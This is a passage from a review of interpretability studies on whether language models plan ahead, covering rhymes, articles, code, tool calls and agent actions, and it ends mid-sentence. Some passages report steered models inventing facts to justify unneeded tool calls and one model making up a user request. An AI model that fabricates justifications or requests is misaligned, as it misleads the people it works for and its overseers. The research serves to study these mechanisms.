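A probe may predict a model's later tokens even if the model does no planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its hidden state at 2 is enough to predict the 6.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore tested both whether a model represents a later word in advance and whether it uses that representation, in the open model families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. On ordinary text, which served as a control, probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes on ordinary text did at that distance. The line-break probes also did better than probes one token later, by a margin that grew from 11 percentage points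 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest.

Ma and Rui tested whether models use the rhyme information present at the line break. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model completed the "fright" line, they replaced its hidden state at the line break with the one from the "fear" line, one layer at a time, and measured the share of second lines that rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, the share reached 0.63 at the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed near zero at every layer, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and replacing the hidden state at that word easily changed the rhyme.

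Gemma-3-27B also starts from the last word, but around layer 30 it moves the rhyme information to the line break. Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier positions. When they changed only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of the second lines took the other rhyme, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

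These rates come from only five pairs of first lines, and the 95% interval around 0.63 runs from 0.48 to 0.78. The difference between models is much larger than the width of that interval. Patching all layers at once at the line break redirected 67% of lines in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in each of the other 13 models. Size alone cannot explain this difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

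The position of an intervention matters because an effect at the wrong position can look like planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, reproduced Anthropic's result. In one Gemma example, inserting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 0.46, but only at the last token before the rhyme. A July 2026 correction adds that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models. Changing a hidden state just before a word appears can show how the model picks that word, but not that it planned the line.

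### "An" because "accountant" is coming

A plan can be as short as two words. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had Qwen3 models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun the model has not yet written.

They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas". But it would write "is" before the name of any capital, so this involves no backward planning.

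The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it. In that model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that favor "an". Switching off the features for the coming noun made models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying those features by five greatly improved a model's choice in sentences it had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which is the more common article and which models can write without preparation.

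The features for "accountant" influence the choice of "an" largely through intermediate features, as they would if the model were working back from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the effect came instead from a resemblance between the two words' vectors. When they changed the noun's features and froze all the others, the effect became much weaker. The models with four and eight billion parameters had a weaker version of the same mechanism. In a similar test with "is" and "are", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs remained but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

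Next-token training should produce this kind of planning. Suppose such sentences continue with "an accountant" 80% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 20% of the time. The best prediction then gives "an" a probability of 0.8, which a model can calculate only by anticipating the noun. The representation of "accountant" helps predict both the article and the noun, which makes it a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' sense. The model does not sacrifice accuracy on the article to steer toward a particular noun.

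Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. Their largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they steered it toward a different rhyme at the end of the first line, it produced that rhyme in about 40% of cases, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the words written under steering led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

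These models usually retrieve the rhyming sound only near the end of the second line, when features that mark the end of a line of verse direct their attention back to the first line. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models also prepared a short phrase, such as "in the" before "night".

### The case for planning in every model

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, interpret similar evidence more generously. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is a universal mechanism. Their method is simpler than Anthropic's because it needs no second network. They average a model's hidden states at one token over 85 first lines that share a rhyme, then do the same for another rhyme. They add 1.5 times the difference between the two averages while the model completes a new couplet.

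Adding this vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Except in the models that rhymed worst, it worked about as often as the model rhymed correctly without it. Adding it at the line break had a large effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. These results agree with Ma and Rui's measurements, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a plan.

Maar and colleagues treat the representation at the last word of the first line as a plan for the coming rhyme. But making the hidden state at "fright" resemble the one at "fear" may only change which word the model treats as the end of the first line. That would also change the rhyme in a model that didn't choose one until the end of the second line. Ma and Rui accordingly describe such models as reading the rhyme word throughout the second line.

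Maar and colleagues found better evidence of planning in the words before the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word of each couplet, then had each model guess the missing word. Every model chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the second lines were leading up to their rhymes. For example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

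This test does not show how early the preparation began, because a model that planned only the last few words would also pass. For example, "Bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". The mechanism that Maar and colleagues traced in Gemma2 9B acts late. Two attention heads attended to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they affected the next token only at some positions, usually toward the end of the line. In four examples, patching the two heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering.

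Steering toward a particular word was also harder than steering toward a rhyme. Steering at the line break changed the probability of ending on "night" or "light" by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Choosing a specific word in advance, as Haiku did with "rabbit", may therefore require a larger model.

An arithmetic test separates planning from improvisation more clearly. If 4 of 7 keys are lost, Gemma3 27B normally answers that there "are 3" left. Steering it at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the answer instead, the model never continued with "1". The steering had therefore changed the number the model was going to give, and the verb changed to match. However, this was one of the most responsive prompts, and steering changed the number in fewer than 10% of cases across the whole set.

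The attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found separate mechanisms for choosing grammatical articles and for writing couplets, and they think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases where planning reduces the loss most. If so, planning in verse is weak evidence that models plan their tool calls, which other studies examine directly.

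### Planning in unexecuted code

Code is a middle case between verse and action. It changes nothing until something runs it, but a token near the end of a line can determine whether the program works. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in short Python exercises that Google's Gemma-2-2B had solved. They count a feature as a plan for a later token if it meets two criteria:

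- **Future-token encoding:** when the researchers convert the feature directly into scores for the vocabulary, the later token is among the highest.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token disappears from the output.

If a feature encodes a later token but has an effect only just before that token, they call it improvisation.

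One exercise asks for a function that sorts pairs such as `('English', 88)` by their second value. Python counts positions from zero, so the second value of a pair x is `x[1]`. The model's solution was

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

After `return sorted(marks`, the model could write a comma and continue, or close the bracket. A feature already active at `sorted` had "1" as its highest-scoring token, although the digit appears nowhere in the prompt, which meets the criterion of future-token encoding. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model wrote `)` instead of the comma and ended the function without writing the 1, which meets the criterion of precursor influence. The shortened program sorts by subject name and fails its tests. The researchers conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was going to write 1 eight tokens later.

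The example is not conclusive. Once the model has closed the bracket, it has no place for a 1, so the later changes follow from the first. Also, the feature may represent "the second value", which the prompt mentions, rather than the digit itself. It would then be useful for both the comma and the 1, like the representation of "accountant".

In another exercise, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. It planned and wrote one formula, `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. Suppressing a feature for the 2 just before the opening bracket made the model write an incorrect recursive definition instead.

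Nainani and colleagues classified 13 of 60 exercises as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 received neither label. Some were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, and others because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar exercises, and even between successive tokens, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it did each. It improvised on Anthropic's carrot couplet, writing "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" mattered only at the final step.

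These results are for an instruction-tuned version of the model, which was trained after pre-training to follow requests. The base version, which had only been pre-trained, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 exercises, all six would have been planning exercises about 1.3% of the time.

The base model often planned in these exercises too, but for the wrong token or for several at once. For the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct 2 and a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature made it answer correctly. Nainani and colleagues therefore think instruction tuning refines planning the base model already has. Maar and colleagues' planning measures were also generally higher after instruction tuning, but they were not zero before it. Looking ahead in text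 thus does not depend on training a model on consequences.

### From one line to many actions

In these experiments, most plans end within the same line of verse or the same expression in code. Plans in ordinary prose are similarly short. The review *Axes of Planning in LLMs + Partial Lit Review* describes experiments on paragraph breaks in which models seemed to plan about 5 to 10 tokens ahead. These experiments found much more information about the new paragraph at the break than in the preceding paragraph, and little sign of a plan for the whole document.

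How far ahead a model plans depends partly on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and measured how much information their hidden states over a prompt contained about their states at each later token. For sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. For routes through a network of points, it stayed high along the route. On short routes, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which would be consistent with the model working backwards from the goal.

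They also contained information about a correct route that the model did not write. They held 7.6 times as much information about that route as about an incorrect one when routes were short, and about 1.5 times as much when routes were longer. These figures are correlations, so they do not show that the models used the information. The longest routes had only six points, so even here the horizon was a handful of tokens.

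An agent whose hidden states represent only the near future can still carry out a long plan. It can write the plan as text and reread it before each command, or it can arrive at the same goal afresh each time. The review gives the example of two robots that both travel a mile north every day, only one of which aims to reach the North Pole. Similarly, an agent that keeps finding its disk full could issue a hundred commands to free space without representing the tenth while it writes the first.

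The methods used on couplets would probably miss a goal such as freeing disk space. They search for a representation of a specific token, such as "rabbit" or "1", and no single token stands for that goal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a kind of action, such as refusing a request, and then tracing its causes. They note that researchers have done little of this.

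The results may also understate how much current agents plan, because most of the models are small and developers have since used more outcome training. In next-token training, a model that fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before it predicts the noun, whereas in outcome training it has to continue from its own "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that exposing models to the consequences of their poor planning may put more pressure on them to plan, but they did not test this.

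Planning further ahead in the text would still not be planning over effects. A model can find a rhyme for "grab it" from the text and its knowledge of English. To predict what `rm -rf old_site/` will do, it also has to represent the state of a server, which it knows only through the text that the harness returns.

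## Whether tool calls are planned by the same internal machinery

A tool call is a string of tokens like any other, so a model could prepare one in the way it prepares "an accountant". Researchers have found signs of coming tool calls in hidden states, and people cite these findings for three different claims:

- an observer can read the coming call from the hidden states before the model writes it;
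- the information that the observer reads helps to cause the call;
- the components that prepare calls are the ones that prepare words in prose, verse and code.

There is good evidence that calls are readable early and some that the readable information matters. The evidence on shared components is only indirect.

### Reading a decision before the reasoning starts

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two open models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each request came with descriptions of the available tools, which did not always fit the request. The researchers trained a probe on the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would call a tool, often hundreds of tokens later.

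The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes did worse 5% of the way into the reasoning and were nearly perfect at its end. The decisions decoded by the probes before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

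The probe predicts hundreds of tokens ahead, much further than the eight or so between a line break and a rhyme. But it predicts only a yes or a no, and the prompt already contains most of the information that determines the answer. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that the model will probably not call the tool. The hidden state may represent how well the tools fit the request, which the model then uses in its reasoning, rather than a decision it has already made.

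A model can also hold such information without acting on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested which tasks each of six models could solve without tools, from sums like 20 + 20 to arithmetic with numbers in the trillions. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model needed a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. Yet Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then used the probe's prediction to choose how the model's reply began, for instance with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". On average, the six models made 38% fewer calls and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy.

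Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool worked less well. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described its intention to call a tool but then never produced a valid call.

### Choosing a tool or understanding the request

After a model decides to call a tool, it still has to choose which one. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a "tool vector" for each tool by averaging a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt over a few requests for that tool. They then predicted the tool for a new request by finding the tool vector closest in direction to the new hidden state. They compared these predictions with the models' actual calls on BFCL, a standard set of function-calling problems.

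| Model | Wrote the correct tool | Correct tool read from its hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 5% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |

In an earlier version of its abstract, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* concluded that base models "encode the right tool before they can emit it". It suggested that pre-training forms the representation and that instruction tuning later connects it to the output.

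The latest version adds a comparison that undermines this. A text encoder, a small network that turns a sentence into a vector, found the correct tool for 81% of the requests. It was given only the request, without a list of tools or a language model's hidden states. It does so well because each request is mostly about one tool's subject. A question about rain in Paris resembles other weather questions more than it resembles a request to send an email, so any system that represents what sentences mean will group requests by tool, even if it can't call tools. The 82% for the base Llama model may therefore show only that the model represents what the requests mean.

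A better test uses cases where the model's choice departs from what the text suggests. On a harder benchmark, in which each request comes with ten similar tools, Gemma 3 4B picked the wrong one 274 times. Its hidden state pointed to the tool it picked in 156 of these cases, and the text encoder did so in 73. Wu, Wang and colleagues also shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed a model's answer. A predictor that ignored the order would match the old and new answers equally often. Gemma's hidden state matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the other answer 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, so neither passed the test the researchers had set in advance. Only Gemma therefore gives good evidence that the hidden state at the end of the prompt follows the model's own choice, and that evidence comes from the last layer,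 just before the output.

The researchers also exchanged tool vectors between the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, each version kept 78 to 93% of the accuracy it had with its own vectors. At the last layer, the base model kept only 54%. Instruction tuning seems to have left the middle layers' representation of a request largely intact and changed more near the output. But if a text encoder can identify the tool from the request alone, the two versions may share a representation of the request rather than a choice of tool.

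The base models' outputs are more informative. When researchers typed the opening of the call, base Gemma 3 27B completed it with the requested tool's name for 14 of 15 requests on a simple list of 15 tools. On BFCL, base Qwen 3 4B wrote the correct tool 58% of the time, and 80% with the opening typed. Base Gemma 3 4B stayed below 3% with or without the opening. Some models, though not all, can therefore choose tools without instruction tuning, perhaps because their pre-training text included tool calls.

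### Changing the call by changing the hidden state

To test whether the early signal affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state before decisions not to call from the average before decisions to call. They added a multiple of this difference to push a model toward a call and subtracted it to push the model away. At the strongest setting they flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of the push. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

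So the direction influences the call. But the researchers applied the push while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote, so the experiment does not show that the model had decided before it began reasoning. A push that continues for hundreds of tokens could also change a decision the model is still making. On one benchmark, the strongest push toward calling flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning switched on and 29% with it switched off. If the reasoning merely justified a decision already made, removing it should have made little difference.

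The models' written reasoning under steering is still worrying. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally replied that it could not play music. Under steering, it again wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two other language models classified such transcripts. They agreed on 58 flips toward a call, of which 53 relied on invented facts, default values or intentions. In the other five, the model acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

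A model's written reasoning can therefore justify a call that has a different cause, but this doesn't show that reasoning usually does so. Here the experimenters caused the call by adding a vector, and nothing in the model's training had prepared it to report such a thing. Ordinary reasoning can also improve decisions. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen3.5-4B reasoned first, it correctly withheld a tool call in 59% of the cases where it should have, compared with 36% without reasoning. It still made about 96% of the calls that were needed.

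Steering can also change which tool a model calls. Wu, Wang and colleagues added the difference between two tool vectors once, at the last token of the prompt. In eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this produced the intended new tool name for 56 to 78% of the 210 possible replacements among 15 tools. Random vectors of the same length succeeded for at most 3 of the 210. On tools from real applications, with newly worded requests, the success rate of steering was 31 to 53%.

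These prompts already ended with the opening of a call, `{"tool": "`, so the tool's name came next. Steering at the last layer can do little more than raise the score of the next token. It never turned `get_weather` into `get_news`, for example, because both names begin with the token `get`. If steering had only this effect, it would not show whether the model plans.

The researchers removed from the steering vector everything that directly raised the scores of tool names, then restored the vector to its original length. In the three models they examined closely, 92 to 100% of the successful switches in the middle layers remained, but almost none did at the last layer. The middle layers therefore seem to represent a tool in some form other than its name, and this representation helps determine the name. The features for "accountant" also favored "an" mainly indirectly. But those features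 represented a word that the model would write after "an", while here the model represents the tool it is about to name.

For an agent with a shell, the tool's name also matters less than the command that follows it, since a call to `bash` can either list a directory or delete it. After a successful switch, some models wrote arguments suited to the new tool, but they did much the same when the researchers typed the new tool's name for them. Attempts to steer the value of an argument failed. These experiments give no sign that a model has already prepared `rm -rf old_site/` when it writes `bash`.

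### A bias toward calling

The models that Shi and colleagues tested called tools far too readily. Qwen3.5-9B made 96% of the calls that were needed but held back in only 38% of the cases where it should have. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 99% and 6%. The hidden states often contained the information needed to hold back, as Sun and colleagues found for other models, which raises the question of why it did not prevent the unnecessary calls.

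Shi and colleagues split each model's hidden states into features and picked out those that were more active before calls and those that were more active before requests for missing information. Let m be the average activity of the first set minus that of the second. They then fitted the formula

P(call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βm + β₀)))

For Qwen3.5-4B, β was about 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, which gives an 89% probability of calling a tool when the two sets are equally active (m = 0). If only the balance between the sets mattered, β₀ would be zero and that probability would be 50%. The probability falls to 50% only at m = −0.53, when the features for holding back are clearly stronger.

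The zero point is partly a convention, because a unit of activity in one set of features may not count for as much as a unit in the other. Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with features from differently trained networks and found a bias toward calling in 34 of 36 settings, so the bias is less likely to be an accident of measurement. They also tried to cancel it by adding a vector of the size that the formula implied. Qwen3.5-9B then correctly held back in 55% of cases, up from 38%, but made 92% of the necessary calls, down from 96%. The method had no effect on Gemma 3 4B and made Gemma 3 1B worse overall, so the bias is at best a partial explanation of over-calling.

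The bias does not come from post-training alone. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B also had it, calling a tool on 66% of the prompts, compared with 59% for the tuned version. The reason may be that the model learned to predict text. If descriptions of tools are usually followed by their use, the model would treat the presence of a tool as evidence that someone is about to use it.

### What reinforcement learning added

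In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. They used a crosscoder, a network that describes the hidden states of two models with one set of features. In their main design, some features were reserved for the trained model, some were reserved for the base model, and the rest were shared.

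Amplifying a single feature found only in the trained model raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. Amplifying all seven selected features of this kind did no better. The single feature responded mainly to formatting, such as the markers that open a tool call. The 65-point gain was the best result from many combinations of features and amplification strengths, and the researchers have not repeated it on new prompts.

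Shportko and colleagues counted a call as correct if the tool's name matched any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not that tool suited the request. In one of their examples, the model at first replied that the request was unclear and asked for details. With the feature amplified, it made up a user request to split a list of numbers into pairs, then called `split_list`, which counted as a success. The feature may therefore affect how readily the model starts a call more than how well it chooses one. They caution that they measured a propensity to make well-formed calls, and that they did not try to get the best tool use out of the base model by prompting.

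They then replaced the base model's hidden states with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Averaged over 48 crosscoders, the share of replies naming a listed tool rose from 0% to 6.8%, without further training of the base model. The base model named the tools in ordinary prose and never produced the required format. This could mean that the base model already contained some information about which tool to use and that reinforcement learning added the ability to call it. But the crosscoders were trained on both models, using text that included 40,000 examples of tool use, so they may have introduced that information from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

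These results fit with the exchange of tool vectors between the two versions of Gemma. In both cases, later training seems to have changed how the model turns a request into a formatted call more than how it represents the request. But both findings come from small models trained on short tasks. Reinforcement learning on long tasks in real environments, where a call is rewarded for what it eventually achieves, could change much more.

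### Are the components shared?

A language model has no separate module for actions, so it generates tool calls with the same layers and weights it uses to write a couplet. It is still an open question whether the particular components that represent a planned word also help to plan a tool call.

There are some reasons to doubt that the same machinery plans both text and tool calls. Hanna and Ameisen found that even within text, choosing "an" and rhyming rely on different mechanisms. Wu, Wang and colleagues steered small models including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B toward other tools, but Ma and Rui could almost never change either of these two models' rhymes by patching the line break. So a model can apparently settle on a tool at the end of a prompt without being able to hold a rhyme at the end of a line. The comparison is loose, because the tool's name came immediately and the rhyme came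 several words later.

In Gemma 3 4B, the two components with the largest individual effects on the choice of tool were attention heads in the middle layers. The five heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B are also in its middle layers. This similarity is only weak evidence that the two tasks share a specific mechanism, because attention heads generally copy information from one position to another.

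No published study appears to have tested the question directly. Ma and Rui list code completion and multi-step reasoning among the tasks that their method should be tried on next. Gemma 3 27B is the natural model for a test, since its rhyme heads are known and its choice of tool can be steered. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Confirm that the five heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, carry the rhyme in the instruction-tuned version of the model.
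2. Disable them by replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated text, and check that the model rhymes less often. If it still rhymes as well as before, it has another route to the rhyme, and the experiment cannot go further with these heads.
3. Give the model tasks in which an early tool call makes sense only because of a later one, such as copying `old_site/` to an archive before deleting it. Count how often it makes the preparatory call with the heads working and with them disabled.
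4. Repeat this with other sets of five heads from the same layers, and with tasks that need only one call, to find out whether any loss is specific to preparation.

The experiment would need short sequences of actions, and the model would have to act without a written plan to reread. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studied agents as they planned and carried out 80 tasks in a simulated household, and found that the plan's trace in their hidden states fell to about a quarter of its strength between the first action and the second. If this is typical, an agent's hidden states hold little of a long plan. The experiment would also need many more examples than the five pairs of lines used to find the heads. It would take about 390 tasks in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the rate of preparatory calls.

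If disabling the rhyme heads reduced preparatory calls more than disabling other heads did, and more than it harmed single calls, this would be the first direct evidence that text lookahead and tool-call planning share components. If it had no such effect, the two could still share components, because the five heads may carry only the sound of a word while other, unidentified components prepare both words and calls. Researchers could then test the reverse by finding the heads that matter for the preparatory call and disabling them while the model chooses between "a" and "an".

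## Whether models foresee the effects of actions and use what they foresee

An agent can prepare a tool call well in advance without representing what the call will do. Planning over effects also requires the model to represent what each possible command would change and to choose between commands on that basis. Probes that predict an upcoming tool call from hidden states test neither requirement, because they show only which call is coming.

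### Finding the better action and choosing the worse one

The most direct evidence comes from *Represented but Not Used*, which studied the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In the first, an agent must cross a five-by-five grid within 24 steps. It sees only the four adjacent cells, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In the second, WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches the instructions. The models often did badly. For example, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 13% of maps, and in 81% of its attempts it got stuck alternating between two moves at least once.

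To find out whether the models had failed to foresee the results, the researchers gave each action a value. In the grid, this is minus the number of steps that would remain to the goal, along the shortest route on the map known so far, with unseen cells counted as free. In the shop, it is the reward the model can expect if it clicks on product a in state s and then carries on as usual:

Q(s, a) = E[final reward | s, a, then the model's usual behavior]

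Q was estimated by having the model continue 40 times from each click, so only the shop value is a forecast of later success. The grid value is a distance that can be worked out from the prompt.

They then trained linear probes to rank the actions, using hidden states from before the model began its reply, and compared the probes' rankings with the models' choices.

| Environment | Model | Model chose the worse action, probe found the better one | Model chose the better action, probe did not find it |
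|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Shop | GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

The researchers call this pattern value-policy dissociation, meaning that the hidden states contain the information that one action is better, but the model chooses another. In the shop, the models chose the better product 49 to 55% of the time, close to chance, while the probes identified it 80 to 84% of the time.

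The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on the correct values, while the models attempted the tasks without such training. A probe might combine facts that the model represents separately, such as the positions of the goal and the obstacles, into a comparison that the model never makes. The grid results partly address this concern, because the probes still ranked the moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour and the goal's direction alone would have been misleading. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it cannot search for a detour, though on such a small grid a weighted sum might come close. In the shop, the overlap in wording between a product and the instructions was already a good guide to the product's value, so the probe there may detect how well a product fits the request rather than forecast what happens after the click.

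### Why steering along the probe's direction did little

If the models had the right information and failed to use it, strengthening that information might improve their choices. The researchers first made the smallest change to the hidden state that would raise the probe's estimate for the better action. This had little effect on the models' preferences at any layer. Larger changes in the same direction worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern across the two tasks.

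A probe can estimate an action's value from a part of the hidden state that the model doesn't use to choose its action. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, both of which are higher for better actions, and the later layers use only the second. A probe can still read the value from the first. Raising only the first number would then change the probe's estimate but not the model's choice.

The researchers therefore measured how hidden states change when values actually differ. For the grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was an obstacle in one and free in the other. For each pair they recorded the change in the hidden state, Δh, and the change in the estimated values of the four moves, Δv. They then fitted a matrix B that predicts the first from the second, by minimizing

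Σ ‖Δh − B Δv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the last term keeps the entries of B small. To change the values by a chosen amount δ, they add Bδ to the hidden state. In the imaginary case, this would raise both numbers, including the one that matters. For the shop, they compared pairs of products on the same page. They call the method Natural Value Transport. It shifted preferences toward the better action more consistently than the probe's direction did, especially in later layers. Random vectors and scrambled versions of B, scaled to the same length, did not reproduce the pattern consistently.

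In a final experiment, the probe picked the better action at each decision, and the transport method pushed the model toward that action. All three models improved in both environments, though some gains were small. Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452, and 55% of its decisions changed. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%.

These gains do not show that the models had already foreseen the results. The shop probe had learned from simulated purchases which clicks lead to high rewards, so it may have added information that the model lacked. In the grid, the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move that the probe ranked highest, which may explain part of the improvement. The transported change may also encode more than value. Marking a cell as an obstacle changes how the model represents that cell, so adding the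 same change later might work by making a route look blocked.

### Models that reason before they act

The prompts in those experiments did not ask for reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at its lowest reasoning setting. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same model reason through a larger grid with a key and a locked door. In three examples, it walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that this direction was blocked. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens, but a broader measurement points the same way. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to name a move. In a subset of decisions, they also asked it six questions about the current state. The preferred move changed 682 times, and any answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong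 to right in only 14 of these cases. Most changes in the preferred move were therefore not corrections of a mistaken belief about the grid.

They also estimated how much the model valued each state from the moves it made. Its moves agreed better with these estimated values after reasoning than before. But the estimates correctly predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves, so they are weak evidence of what the model preferred.

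Okcu and colleagues had no more success steering along a simple direction. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing the entire hidden state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with one from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Adding text had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where its confidence had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

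When a model reasons, a forecast may influence its action mainly after the model has written it down. That would make effect planning easier to observe, but not completely visible. When a decision appeared in the reasoning, the model's preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

### Training models to predict what an action will return

If agents choose badly because they foresee results poorly, training them to predict results should help. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tests this with a version of its terminal simulator, a 35-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to predict the responses of terminals, search engines and other software. A judge model scored most of the predictions, and automatic checks scored some. The model called no tools during this training, but with no further training its scores as an agent rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on a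 benchmark of terminal tasks and from 62.3% to 71.3% on a function-calling benchmark unlike anything in the prediction training. When its reasoning included an explicit prediction of the next response, the prediction was correct 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training.

One task shows how a better prediction can change an action. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as an unknown recipient. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would choose a route before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. The trained model predicted that the server would check the recipient first, which meant new routing settings could not help. It added the address to the table of known recipients, and the task's tests passed. This is effect planning written out as text, because a prediction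 about the server ruled out one action and favored another. But it is only one selected case. The benchmark gains could also reflect better general reasoning, since the comparison did not include a model with the same amount of training on something else.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, provide a better control on a smaller scale. They trained one model to earn rewards and to predict the next observation from the same interactions:

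total loss = reward loss + λ × prediction loss

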